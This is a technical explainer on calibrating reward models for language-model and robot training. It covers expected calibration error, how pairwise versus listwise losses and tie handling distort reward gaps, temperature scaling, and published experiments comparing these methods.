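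| Bin | Pairs in it | Average prediction | Observed frequency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70–80% | A over B, B over C | 73.8% | 66.7% | 7.1 points |
| 80–90% | A over C | 88.9% | 80.0% | 8.9 points |

Two thirds of the comparisons fall in the lower bin, so the ECE is 7.7 percentage points.

A program that measures calibration should count each comparison in both directions, as *RewardUQ* (2026), a study of uncertainty in reward models, explains. Preference datasets list the preferred answer first. If the program scored only that order, the first answer would win 100% of the time in every bin of predicted probabilities, and even a perfectly calibrated model would look miscalibrated.

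A low ECE can be misleading. A reward model that gives every answer the same score has learned nothing, but its ECE is zero if each pair is counted in both orders, because it predicts 50% for every pair and the observed rate is also 50%. Errors can also cancel within a bin. If a model predicts 70% for two equal-sized groups of prompts, and the true rates are 80% for the easy questions and 60% for the hard ones, the bin shows no error. The definitions of Thies and colleagues, including full-ranking calibration, also allow this cancellation, because they pool all prompts that receive the same prediction.

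Small bins can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. With 50 independent comparisons in a bin and a true probability of 65%, the observed rate differs from the true probability by about 5 points on average, by chance alone. This gap is usually larger if the comparisons come from a few rankings.

The measure becomes uninformative for long rankings. Fifteen items have about 1.3 trillion possible orders, so nearly every predicted probability is close to zero, as is every difference. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend checking pairs first, then triples only if the pairs look acceptable. They treat an ECE above 0.1 for pairs as clear evidence that longer rankings are uncalibrated too.

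They tested several ranking models in this way, on data that included 602 rankings of 15 films and 170 rankings of six German political parties. Plackett-Luce and Mallows models were generally poorly calibrated. The best method for pairs split each ranking into all its pairs and trained a separate classifier for every pair of items. Calibration became poor when the researchers converted those classifiers' predictions into Plackett-Luce weights. They attribute this to rank breaking, but the separate classifiers were trained on the same rankings, broken into pairs. For pairs, at least, the conversion itself is a more likely cause, because it forces all the pair probabilities to fit one score per item. A reward model has to satisfy the same constraint.

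### Why the right order is not enough

Suppose one language model always gives answer B, and another gives A half the time and C half the time. The true rewards for A, B and C are 1.39, 0.69 and 0, so both language models earn 0.69 on average. The reward model trained on best and worst answers scores the three answers at 2.08, 0.88 and 0. It ranks them correctly, but it gives the second language model an average of 1.04 and the first 0.88.

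Reinforcement learning depends on the gaps in a more direct way. The penalty for drifting from the starting model, or *reference model*, is usually β times the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the language model's answer probabilities have moved. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain. This means that r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] must be the same for every answer y to a prompt, where π and π_ref are the probabilities under the trained and reference models. Rearranging gives

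π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β).

The trained model's odds of A over B are therefore the reference odds multiplied by e^(gap/β), so the gap and β affect those odds only through their ratio.

If the reference model gives A and B equally often, the true reward gap is ln 2, and β is 0.25, the trained model prefers A by 16 to 1. If a judge's preference for whichever response is shown first shrinks the gap to 36% of that size, the odds fall to 2.7 to 1. This is equivalent to raising β by a factor of 2.8, so lowering β to 0.09 restores the original odds.

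Tuning β works only if the error is the same everywhere. Suppose a dataset pairs the best answer with the worst, chosen from four candidates for some prompts and sixteen for others. In the earlier example with one good answer among equal rivals, the learned gaps were ln 4 and ln 16 instead of ln 2. With β at 0.25, the odds become 256 to 1 for the first group of prompts and 65,536 to 1 for the second, when both should be 16 to 1. Doubling β corrects the first group but leaves the second at 256 to 1. Training would push much harder on the second group, where it would also be more likely to exploit flaws in the reward model.

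The network can learn two scales only if it can distinguish the two groups. When the number of candidates varies at random between similar prompts, the network learns a compromise between the scales that β can largely correct. Tie rates cause more trouble because they vary with features the network can detect. Easy questions produce more ties, so splitting ties compresses the gaps on easy questions more than on hard ones.

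Some training algorithms remove part of the problem. GRPO, in its original form, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts their average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so doubling every gap on one prompt changes nothing. Uneven errors remain among the answers to a single prompt, such as a top gap stretched by 74% and a lower one by 26%. Dividing by the standard deviation also discards true differences in scale, since a prompt whose answers hardly differ ends up with the same spread of rewards as one whose answers differ greatly. DPO follows the formula above without this normalisation, so inflated gaps move the language model further from its starting point.

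Rescaling rewards doesn't change which of several answers to a prompt ranks best, but it does change which pairs pass a threshold. If a developer keeps only pairs with a learned gap above 1, and the learned gaps are half the true ones, a pair needs a true gap above 2 to be kept. Thresholds on individual scores are even less reliable, because comparing answers within each prompt doesn't set a common zero point across prompts.

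Distorted reward gaps can reverse which language model scores higher on average across prompts. Suppose model X leads model Y by 0.5 on half the prompts and trails by 0.4 on the other half, so X is ahead by 0.05 on average. If the reward model doubles the gaps on the second half only, Y appears to lead by 0.15 on average.

### A test set with the same flaw

Developers usually test on a held-out part of their preference data, so the test pairs have gone through the same conversion as the training pairs. The reward model trained on best-against-worst pairs predicts the win rates in such pairs almost exactly. Its ECE is close to zero on a test set of these pairs, compared with 7.7 points on the new comparisons.

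Testing on best-against-worst pairs alone also inflates the measured accuracy. The model picks the right winner in 80% of those pairs but in 71% of comparisons spread evenly over the three pairs, although its scores are the same in both tests.

A calibration test on data from the same source also misses other distortions. When a judge strongly favours the first slot and the display order is random, an answer that would otherwise be preferred at odds of 2 to 1 wins only 56% of the time. It wins 56% of the test pairs as well, so the compressed reward model looks calibrated. The same happens if the developer settles ties by tossing a coin in both the training and test data. A good result on such a test shows that the network fitted its training labels well, but those labels may be wrong.

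An independent test needs new comparisons. A developer can pick two answers to a prompt at random, regardless of rank, and ask people which they prefer. If the developer also records each answer's display position and any ties, they can measure the effects of both instead of building them into the test.

The simplest analysis is a logistic regression of the new outcomes on the learned reward gaps, without an intercept. A slope of 1 means the scale is right on average, a slope above 1 means the rewards are compressed, and a slope below 1 means they are inflated. For the model trained on best and worst answers, the slope is 0.66. Fitting separate slopes for different list lengths, tie rates and kinds of prompt would show whether the error is uniform, which a single slope or ECE can't show.

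The number of annotators matters if the developer compares predictions with the vote on each pair. Halpern and colleagues prove that using few annotators adds a constant to the expected squared error, even for a perfect model. If 60% of people prefer an answer and four people vote on it, the vote share differs from 60% by chance, and this adds 0.06 to the expected error. Every model looks worse as a result, but the model with the lowest expected error stays the same. Binned ECE avoids most of this problem because it averages over many pairs before comparing, so it can work with one vote per pair.

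### Reward models on RewardBench 2

Thies and colleagues also measured the calibration of published reward models, using the benchmark *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). Most of its prompts have four answers, one of them correct. For the leaderboard's reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, they calculated each answer's Plackett-Luce probability of coming first and sorted all these probabilities into ten equal bins. They left out the "Ties" category because its prompts can have several correct answers.

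The printed formula divides each raw reward by the sum of the four rewards. Bradley-Terry rewards can be negative, so the results wouldn't always be valid probabilities. The researchers probably exponentiated the rewards first.

Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate too. The models' ECE ranking agreed most closely with the overall leaderboard score, though not perfectly. Among the categories, agreement was strongest for safety and spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. The researchers suggest that a model's confidence matches correctness less well in mathematics than in areas where quality varies gradually, because a small slip makes a mathematical answer entirely wrong.

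This test measures how well a model's confidence predicts correctness, not how well it matches annotators' preferences. Suppose people prefer the correct answer to each of the three wrong ones by 4 to 1, and the reward model has learned exactly those preferences. It gives the correct answer a 57% chance of coming first and each wrong answer 14%. The benchmark counts the correct answer as best every time, so this model would have an ECE of 21 points despite matching its annotators perfectly. Inflating the gaps between its rewards would lower its ECE. A model that scored all four answers equally would predict 25% for each and have an ECE of zero. Ranking models by ECE therefore can't show whether rank breaking compressed or inflated their rewards.

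*RewardBench 2* also tests reward models on choosing the best of several answers and on training a language model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Some reward models whose base model or training prompts differed from the language model's did well on the benchmark and at choosing answers but lagged in PPO. Scale errors would produce this pattern, because choosing answers requires only the right order. Unfamiliar answers would also produce it, because PPO gradually changes what the language model writes. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

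Even among better-matched reward models, benchmark accuracy was a poor predictor of training results. Six of them scored between 59.9 and 68.7 on the benchmark, while the language models trained on them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.4 on downstream tasks.

### Rescaling the gaps

The simplest fix is *temperature scaling*, which divides every reward gap by a constant T before the logistic function turns it into a probability. According to the online course site ApX, developers usually choose the T that minimises the log loss or the ECE on held-out pairs. Predictions become less confident when T is above 1 and more confident when it is below 1, but the order of the answers stays the same.

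For the model trained on best and worst answers, the new comparisons give a T of 1.51, the inverse of the slope of 0.66. This shrinks the gaps from 1.20 and 0.88 to 0.79 and 0.58, and the ECE falls from 7.7 points to about 0.2. The model is less well calibrated than this ECE suggests. It still overstates A's chance against B by 2.2 points and understates B's chance against C by 2.5 points, but the errors nearly cancel because both predictions fall in the same bin.

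If the held-out pairs come from the same best-against-worst conversion as the training pairs, the best T is 1, so the repair does nothing and the gaps stay inflated. Because T is a single number, a few hundred new comparisons can be more useful for fitting it than a hundred thousand old ones.

In reinforcement learning, temperature scaling adds nothing for a developer who already tunes β. It's more useful for setting thresholds and reporting preference probabilities. Separate temperatures for different list lengths or kinds of prompt could correct errors that tuning β can't, provided each group has enough new comparisons.

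### Uncertainty estimates

An *uncertainty-aware* reward model gives each answer a range of rewards instead of a single score, so a developer can penalise or filter out answers whose rewards are uncertain. *RewardUQ* compares four ways of producing the range. The first trains 20 small scoring networks on top of the same language model and uses the spread of their scores. The second trains eight lightly modified copies of the language model. The third randomly switches off parts of a DPO-trained model, and the fourth calculates the range from a statistical approximation for the final layer.

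The pairwise loss doesn't fix a zero point for the scores. Two reward models in an ensemble can therefore agree on every gap between responses and still give scores that differ by 5, which would look like high uncertainty. *RewardUQ* prevents this by adding a penalty that keeps the scores centred near zero.

The four methods had similar calibration when trained on UltraFeedback and tested on the first version of RewardBench, with an ECE below 0.1. Smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 50% and were slightly overconfident when their predictions were further from 50%. No method was consistently best on a score that combined accuracy with confidence. The ECE was low partly because the researchers first discarded settings whose ECE on validation data exceeded 0.05.

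Ensembles and similar methods estimate the uncertainty in rewards that comes from limited data, but they don't detect a distortion that all the data share. If 20 reward models all train on best-against-worst pairs, they learn the same inflated gaps between rewards, and their agreement makes those gaps look more certain than they are.

### Recording how strong a preference is

Developers can rescale rewards after training to try to correct the gaps between them. They can also collect or keep labels that give more information about the size of a gap than a single win or loss does.

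When several people judge the same pair, the simplest label that preserves their disagreement is the share of votes for each response. Halpern and colleagues note that many datasets instead reduce the votes to a majority decision. This inflates the learned reward gap. If each person prefers A to B with probability 2/3, a majority of five people prefers A 79% of the time, and the gap rises from 0.69 to 1.32. Training on the vote shares avoids the inflation because a 3 to 2 vote counts as three fifths of a win for one response and two fifths for the other.

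The paper also replaces the single reward model with an ensemble. Each member counts as a weighted vote for the answer it scores higher, and the ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if the weighted share of votes for an answer matches the share of annotators who prefer it. If 60% of annotators prefer A, members with a total weight of 0.6 should score A higher. The size of the gap between a member's scores doesn't matter, so rescaling them doesn't affect calibration.

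Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard in general, but a small one can come close. The number of members needs to grow only in proportion to 1/ε to bring the mean squared error below ε. Each new member was trained on the errors left by the previous ones, and then all the weights were adjusted. On four datasets with several judgments per pair, ensembles of two to four models based on Llama 3 8B had lower calibration error on new prompts than any single reward that always votes for one side. That baseline is weak because it must predict 100% for A even when only 60% of people prefer A, whereas an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict 60%. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an ensemble is better calibrated than a Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares. The clearer benefit of an ensemble is that its members can represent groups with opposed tastes, whose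 preferences no single score can fit.

Graded labels, such as "slightly better", are another source of information. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) propose a way to train on these and on ties, which win-or-loss training discards. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, note that existing methods usually handle grades with ad hoc changes to the loss, such as requiring a larger reward gap for a stronger preference. The developer then sets the reward scale by hand. If the developer requires a gap of 2 for "much better", but answers with that label win 75% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.1, the rewards will be inflated.

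*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead changes the reward model's output. The model gives each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, and the chance that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B. Further training uses labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" to tie the ratings to absolute quality, which puts different prompts on a common scale and makes thresholds more meaningful. On RewardBench, the ECE of a 32-billion-parameter model fell from 26.7% before this training to 10.6% with ratings and 5.2% with the quality labels. This improvement is large, but it doesn't show how much replacing the pairwise loss would improve calibration, because the starting point was a general-purpose language model rather than a Bradley-Terry reward model, and the researchers calculated ECE on the three quality levels rather than on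 pairs. The paper does make that comparison for accuracy, and models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss were 1.1 to 2.1 points less accurate.

*ResponseRank*, a method by Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), uses only the order of preference strengths. The developer takes several comparisons, ranks them from the clearest preference to the weakest, and adds a dummy comparison with a gap of 0 at the end. The loss is the Plackett-Luce loss for this ranking, with reward gaps in place of rewards. For two comparisons with gaps s1 and s2, of which the first is clearer, the probability is

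[e^s1 / (e^s1 + e^s2 + 1)] × [e^s2 / (e^s2 + 1)].

The last factor is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability of the second preference. With only one comparison, the whole formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

The researchers tried three measures of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair. Ranking the comparisons by how much the annotators agreed raised accuracy on *RewardBench 2* by 3.0 points over the ordinary pairwise loss. Using the annotators' own labels of "clear" or "slight" raised it by 0.6 points, which could be chance. Response times didn't help, perhaps because annotators also had to fill in ratings and justifications. Agreement, the only measure that clearly helped, is expensive to collect because it requires several judgments of the same pair.

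These tests measured whether strength information improves the order of answers. Kaufmann and colleagues propose the *Pearson distance correlation* to measure how closely the sizes of the learned gaps correlate with those of the true gaps. Multiplying all the learned gaps by the same factor doesn't change it, so it isolates the uneven errors that tuning β can't correct. Over the three pairs in the running example, it is 0.97 for the model trained on the best and worst answers and 0.77 for the one trained on the top two. In simulations, *ResponseRank* generally scored higher on this measure than the pairwise loss did. Calculating it requires the true rewards, which exist only in simulations, so with real annotators a developer must rely on repeated judgments of the same pairs instead.

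## What experiments comparing pairwise and listwise training found

For rankings of four to nine answers, the listwise loss in theory has a small advantage over the pairwise loss if annotators follow the Plackett-Luce model, and often a disadvantage if they don't. Researchers have compared the two kinds of loss on language models and simulated robots. Most measured how well the trained model or robot performed, not how accurate its rewards were, and most used rankings from another model or an automatic check instead of people.

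### Four ways to train on a list

Search-engine researchers devised most listwise losses. Raters grade the documents that a query returns, and a network learns scores that put them in order.

*ListMLE* is the Plackett-Luce loss under another name.

*ListNet* looks only at first choices. It turns the labels into target shares that add up to 1 and minimises

loss = −Σ target(i) × ln[e^s(i) / Σ e^s(j)]

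where s(i) is the score of answer i and the inner sum runs over the whole list. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, set each target to the answer's label divided by the sum of the labels. The loss is smallest when the predicted first-choice probabilities equal the targets, so the labels directly fix the gaps between scores.

*LambdaRank* keeps the pairwise loss but multiplies each pair's term by a weight,

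Δ(i, j) = |G(i) − G(j)| × |1/D(i) − 1/D(j)|.

G(i) is 2^label − 1, and D(i) is the logarithm of one plus the answer's place in the model's current ranking. A pair therefore counts more if its labels differ a lot or if the model ranks one of its answers near the top. The factor that depends on D is about 21 times larger for answers in first and second place than for answers in seventh and eighth. The loss is listwise because a pair's weight depends on how the model ranks the other answers.

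The listwise form of DPO is ListMLE with DPO's implicit reward as the score. DPO's formula for the reward contains a hard-to-compute term that depends only on the prompt. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that this term cancels at every choice in the Plackett-Luce formula, as it does in a single pair.

In web search, listwise training can beat pairwise training, but according to Liu, Qin and colleagues, the result depends on the loss. ListMLE is not competitive there because it enforces an order regardless of how far apart the labels are. ListNet works best when few documents have a positive label, as in click data. Lambda weights do well on *discounted cumulative gain*, a standard search measure that gives more credit for putting good documents near the top. Since that measure depends only on order, it can't show which loss learns the right scale.

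### The same eight answers with different losses

*LiPO* gives the cleanest comparison on language models. It trained T5-large (770 million parameters) to summarise Reddit posts and to act as a helpful assistant. For each prompt, eight answers were sampled, and an 11-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences compared every pair. Each answer's label was its average probability of winning. Every run used the same lists and β, so only the loss varied. The pairwise loss used all the pairs in a list.

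The table shows how often PaLM 2, a larger Google model, preferred the trained model's answer to the reference answer in the dataset. The 95% intervals are about one point either way.

| Loss | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| Listwise DPO (ListMLE) | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| Lambda weights | 68.3% | 47.9% |
| ListNet | 58.6% | 28.9% |

The Plackett-Luce likelihood did no better than all pairs. The researchers also trained an 11-billion-parameter model and scored everything again with the reward model that had supplied the labels. Across both sizes, both tasks and both judges, all-pairs DPO was ahead in six of eight comparisons and trailed by less than 0.1 points in the other two. This is compatible with the theory. For eight equally good answers, the variance formulas imply that the pairwise loss needs about 13% more rankings for the same precision, a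 difference that would be hard to detect in win rates.

ListNet's poor result probably comes from its targets. The eight labels average 0.5, so they add up to 4. If the two best answers have labels of 0.9 and 0.8, their targets are 22.5% and 20%, which correspond to a gap of only 0.12 between their scores. Training stops pushing the scores apart at that gap. The paper similarly attributes the result to the loss, which suits lists with few positive labels, whereas all eight of these answers are plausible.

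Lambda weights depend on how far apart the labels are. The other two order-based losses, all-pairs DPO and ListMLE, use only the order, so they treat labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. But lambda weights also break the rule for unbiased pairs, because they give the winner's pair with the last answer more weight than its pair with the runner-up. When only ranks are available, *LiPO* computes labels from them. Applied to Plackett-Luce rankings of three answers with weights of 4, 2 and 1, this method gives reward gaps of 0.78 and 0.75 between neighboring answers, when both should be 0.69. The order is right and the gaps are only mildly inflated, but a benchmark win doesn't mean that the rewards are more accurate.

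When human raters compared the outputs, they chose the lambda-trained model's summary as the best 40% of the time, the all-pairs model's 19% and the ListMLE model's 16%. For dialogue, the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. The raters showed no clear preference between the all-pairs and ListMLE models, which are the main comparison here.

One small experiment trained directly on human rankings, using about 2,600 prompts from the OpenAssistant dataset with three ranked answers each. All-pairs DPO won 25.5% of comparisons with the reference answer, ListMLE won 23.5%, and lambda weights won 27.1%. The test had only 155 prompts, so the best and worst results differ by fewer than six prompts. The paper measures win rates and quality ratings, not calibration.

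### A large gap in ranked choice optimisation

Tang and Feng found a much larger difference. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write five answers to each of about 64,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, and a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored and ranked them. They then compared several ways of using the rankings:

- DPO on one pair, the best answer against the worst
- DPO on all seven pairs implied by the top two of five
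- a listwise logit loss, which uses the first one or two factors of the Plackett-Luce formula
- a loss based on a variant of the Mallows model.

GPT-4.1-mini judged the results. AlpacaEval 2 compares the model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's, and its length-controlled score corrects for judges' tendency to favor longer answers. Arena-Hard has 500 technical problems. The UltraFeedback test compares the model's answers with the preferred answers in that dataset.

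| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% | 62.4% |
| DPO, all seven pairs | 33.0% | 38.5% | 29.6% | 52.0% |
| Logit loss, best only | 41.3% | 48.1% | 35.6% | 64.6% |
| Logit loss, top two | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% | 64.0% |
| Mallows, best against worst | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% | 66.3% |
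| Mallows, top two | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% | 68.9% |

On UltraFeedback, the model trained on all pairs scores 12 points lower than the one trained with the logit loss on the same top-two rankings. The standard errors are about one point, so the choice of test questions can't explain the gap. But under Plackett-Luce, keeping all the pairs from a top-two ranking doesn't distort the learned rewards, and both losses should lead to the same rewards, so the gap must have another cause.

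### Why all pairs did badly here

The weighting of the pairs is an unlikely cause. When DPO training starts, every answer has an implicit reward of zero, so it is easy to calculate how strongly each loss pushes each answer up or down:

| | Winner | Runner-up | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven pairs | +2.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Logit loss, top two | +0.80 | +0.55 | −0.45 |

Apart from their overall size, the two rows are almost the same, with a correlation of 0.99. At least at the start, the two losses produce nearly the same change.

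Repetition is a more likely cause of the harm from splitting. The winner and the runner-up each appear in four of the seven pairs, and each of the other answers appears in two. If the pairs are separate training examples, one pass through the data processes 14 answers per prompt instead of five. Tang and Feng say splitting greatly enlarged the dataset, which suggests they treated the pairs separately. InstructGPT's reward model overfitted when its pairs were treated this way. In *LiPO*, by contrast, the loss for each prompt covered all the pairs in its list, and splitting did no visible harm.

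The number of updates may also matter. Training took 11.5 hours on all pairs, 3.5 hours with the logit loss and 1.5 hours on one pair per prompt. At the same batch size, seven times as many pairs mean about seven times as many updates. The longer run may need a lower learning rate or a larger β, so settings that suit one pair per prompt could work poorly for seven.

The labels make this worse because they come from a scoring model that ranks each list once, by fixed scores, and so never produces reversals. The consistency theorem relies on reversals to limit the learned gaps. Without them, the gaps depend on how long and how fast the reward model trains.

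The scoring model also puts nearly equal answers in a strict order. Chen and colleagues found that DPO did worse when they added near-ties to the training data as wins. This could help explain why training on all pairs did worse than training on only the best-against-worst pair, but not why it did worse than the logit loss, which uses the same order.

The comparison changes the loss, the repetition and probably the number of updates at the same time. A fairer test would put a prompt's seven pairs in one update and tune each loss separately. The comparison also used no human rankings and didn't measure calibration, so it is weak evidence that splitting a ranking distorts rewards.

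The advantage of the listwise logit loss over training on one pair is also uncertain. With top-two lists, it scores 7.5 points higher on raw AlpacaEval 2 but 1.1 points lower on the length-controlled version, so the gain may come largely from longer answers. When GPT-5-mini judged Arena-Hard instead, DPO on one pair scored 25.9%, compared with 24.9% for the logit loss and 25.8% for the Mallows loss, both trained on the top two.

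### A loss that learns only the order

The Mallows loss outperforms DPO even when both are trained on the same single pair, scoring 8.5 points higher on raw AlpacaEval 2 and 3.9 points higher on UltraFeedback. Training it on top-two lists adds another 4.3 and 2.6 points, respectively. The shape of the loss therefore matters at least as much as the extra answers.

For one pair with reward gap g, the loss is proportional to σ(−g) instead of −ln σ(g). Because σ(−g) never exceeds 1, a pair that the model gets badly wrong has little influence, which may protect against labelling errors. The loss also gives more weight to prompts on which preferences seem more consistent.

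However, this loss can't learn how strong a preference is. If annotators choose A over B two thirds of the time, the average loss is

⅔ σ(−g) + ⅓ σ(g) = ⅔ − ⅓ σ(g)

which keeps falling as g grows. The best-fitting gap is infinite whether A wins 51% or 99% of comparisons. The approach with some of the best benchmark scores would therefore be a poor way to train a calibrated reward model.

Its results on other models were mixed. On Gemma-2-9B-it, the Mallows loss with top-two lists beat ordinary DPO by 3.7 points on raw AlpacaEval 2 but trailed it by 2.4 on the length-controlled version. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, it beat DPO by 6.3 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and matched it on Arena-Hard.

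Ranking more of the answers did not help much. With the Mallows loss and five answers, the length-controlled score fell from 42.0% when the top two were ranked to 41.1% for the top three and 39.9% for the top four, which is equivalent to a full ranking. The raw score also fell. Arena-Hard rose slightly, to 37.7% for the top three and 37.4% for the top four, but the change was well within its margin of error. Tang and Feng suggest that evaluators find it harder to order the weaker answers. That is plausible for people, but a reward model did the ranking here, so the result is not evidence about human fatigue. With the logit loss, even ranking the second-best answer did not clearly help, since naming only the best answer scored slightly higher on three of the four measures.

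### Forcing an order on tied answers

*Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how a listwise loss such as ListMLE can cause problems when it requires a complete order that the labels don't contain. The researchers trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on mathematics and programming, with eight attempts per problem. An automatic check marked each mathematical answer as correct or incorrect and scored each program by the share of tests it passed. If four of the eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct, only 16 of the 28 pairs have a real winner, and ListMLE imposes an arbitrary order on the other 12.

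The alternative, GraphDPO, compares each answer only with strictly worse ones, using a softmax like the one in the Plackett-Luce formula, so it never compares tied answers. The table gives the share of problems solved on two mathematics tests and the pass rate on hidden tests for the programming benchmark APPS.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 87.1% | 82.7% | 68.4% |
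| ListMLE | 88.8% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| Lambda weights | 89.7% | 85.4% | 69.0% |
| GraphDPO | 92.4% | 87.4% | 72.9% |

Going from one pair to a Plackett-Luce loss on eight answers changed results little. GraphDPO did better than ListMLE, which suggests that imposing an order on tied answers does harm. GraphDPO also beat lambda weights by two to four points. The GraphDPO paper says that lambda weights impose an order on tied answers too, but the formula in *LiPO* includes only pairs with different labels. If the researchers used that formula, ties can't explain GraphDPO's lead over lambda weights.

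The experiment doesn't include DPO on all untied pairs, so it can't show whether splitting a list into pairs loses anything. The labels measure correctness, so there are no human preferences to calibrate the rewards against.

### Reward models for robots

Robotics researchers usually train a separate reward model, which makes the comparison closer to InstructGPT's setup. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* varied only what happened after the ranking. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by progress on a task. One reward model trained on the Plackett-Luce likelihood of the rankings, another on all their pairs, and a third on separate pairs collected one per query. Each method made four queries per round, and the researchers repeated every run with five random seeds.

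The table shows how often the robot succeeded, averaged over the three list lengths where there was a list.

| Reward training | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | 80% | 47% | 30% |
| All pairs from the rankings | 85% | 48% | 29% |
| Separate pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% |

The paper tested the two ranking-based methods against each other for each task and list length. One of the nine tests, for pressing a button with lists of five, favoured Plackett-Luce (p = 0.045), but correcting for the nine tests raised the p-value to 0.405. Despite this null result, the experiment could have missed a substantial difference between the losses, because some of the averages have standard errors of around 20 points.

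Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, found that a pairwise loss beat a listwise one on most tasks. They built ranked lists of short clips of robot behaviour from simulated judgments based on the true reward. The average success rate over eight tasks was 75% with the pairwise loss and 67% with the listwise loss when they used 500 judgments, and 83% and 70% when they used 1,000.

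The researchers used a form of ListNet as their listwise loss, not the Plackett-Luce likelihood. ListNet needs a target reward for every clip, and they spaced these targets evenly by rank. The listwise loss therefore imposed a reward scale that the data didn't support, while the pairwise loss allowed the scale to be learned. Even so, the listwise loss did much better on the object-sweeping task, at nearly 100% compared with 78% for the pairwise loss.

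The same paper contains rare evidence that the scale of rewards affects what a robot learns. Most runs replaced the Bradley-Terry formula with r(i) / (r(i) + r(j)), so the network's output for a clip corresponds to the exponential of the usual reward. In principle, this keeps the order of the clips but widens the gaps among the best ones. With the same ranked lists, the change raised average success from 46% to 75%. Part of the gain came from faster learning, because the difference shrank to 75% against 81% when the reward models trained for longer.

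Choi and colleagues also measured the correlation between learned and true rewards on one task, closing a box. With the Bradley-Terry formula, the correlation rose from 0.76 for independent pairs to 0.85 for pairs from ranked lists, and with the other formula it rose from 0.74 to 0.96. Correlation comes closer to testing the scale of the rewards than success rate does, but it doesn't measure calibration, because doubling every reward would leave it unchanged.

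In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) point out that earlier theoretical guarantees for learning from rankings don't improve as the lists get longer, and some, such as the listwise bound of Zhu and colleagues, get worse. According to *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Lee, Yi and Oh's own guarantee improves with length if the options are suitably informative. But they also found that splitting the rankings into pairs could be faster and work better in practice than fitting a Plackett-Luce model to the same rankings.

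### Reward models for text

Direct comparisons on reward models for text have produced different results because they use the listwise formula for different things. In *RLHF and IIA*, a softmax loss on best-of-four choices made the reward model favour the minority's kind of answer, while training on pairs did not. Kaufmann and colleagues used a Plackett-Luce loss to rank comparisons by strength of preference, not answers by quality, so their gain in accuracy isn't evidence about the effect of splitting rankings into pairs. Their method can also use comparisons without strength labels by giving each an ordinary Bradley-Terry term.

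*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that listwise reward models are better calibrated because they learn an absolute reward scale. The Plackett-Luce loss can't teach them an absolute scale because, like the pairwise loss, it depends only on the gaps between scores. Win rates and success rates can't show whether listwise or pairwise models are better calibrated on data from real annotators.

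### What a ranking costs

The guide also says that ranking five answers is faster than judging all ten pairs separately. That is probably true, but when the answers are about equally good, the ranking is only as precise as judgments of five independent pairs. Those pairs would contain ten answers, so ranking halves the reading needed for the same precision, provided that annotators rank as carefully as they compare.

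An annotator can also build a ranking from two-way comparisons. In Choi and colleagues' method, the annotator places each new clip in the list by binary search, comparing it with the middle clip, then with the middle clip of the remaining half, and so on. Each judgment produced about 11 pairs on average. With equal numbers of judgments and the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, training on these pairs led to an average success rate of 46%, compared with 40% for independent pairs. After longer training, the rates were 75% and 57%, respectively.

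Three features of that experiment favour ranked lists. The simulated judgments contained no errors, so every implied pair was correct. The lists could also grow long, and binary search saves more comparisons on longer lists. Sorting nine answers takes at most 21 comparisons instead of 36, while sorting four takes up to five instead of six. Finally, the simulated judgments included few ties. When the researchers made ties more common, the benefit of lists shrank, and on one task it almost disappeared.

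When the researchers reversed up to 30% of judgments on two tasks, ranked lists lost less performance than independent pairs did, even though a single wrong answer during the search can put a clip in the wrong place and so mislabel many pairs. In a small test with real judgments, one of the researchers made 200 comparisons for each method. The robot then pressed a button successfully 78% of the time with ranked lists and 38% with independent pairs. This is the clearest result with human judgments in favour of ranking, but it comes from one task and one person who was not an independent annotator. Both methods also used the pairwise Bradley-Terry loss, so the test compares ways of collecting data, not training losses.

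The practical drawback is that each comparison depends on the previous answer, so several annotators can't work on one list at the same time.

For AI judges, labelling effort is measured by the number of queries. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, a query ranking five images implied ten pairs and a query comparing two images gave one, but the rankings led to no visible improvement. Making one query per round instead of four reduced the total from 728 to 182, but on the drawer task with lists of three, it also reduced success from 74% to 49% with Plackett-Luce and from 83% to 55% with all pairs. The lists in *LiPO* saved no labelling, because the reward model had to compare every pair of answers to produce the labels.

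These studies count judgments and queries, not the time people spend on them. They also can't show whether ranking made annotators less careful, because InstructGPT and the Google study report agreement rates without comparable rates for separate pairs.
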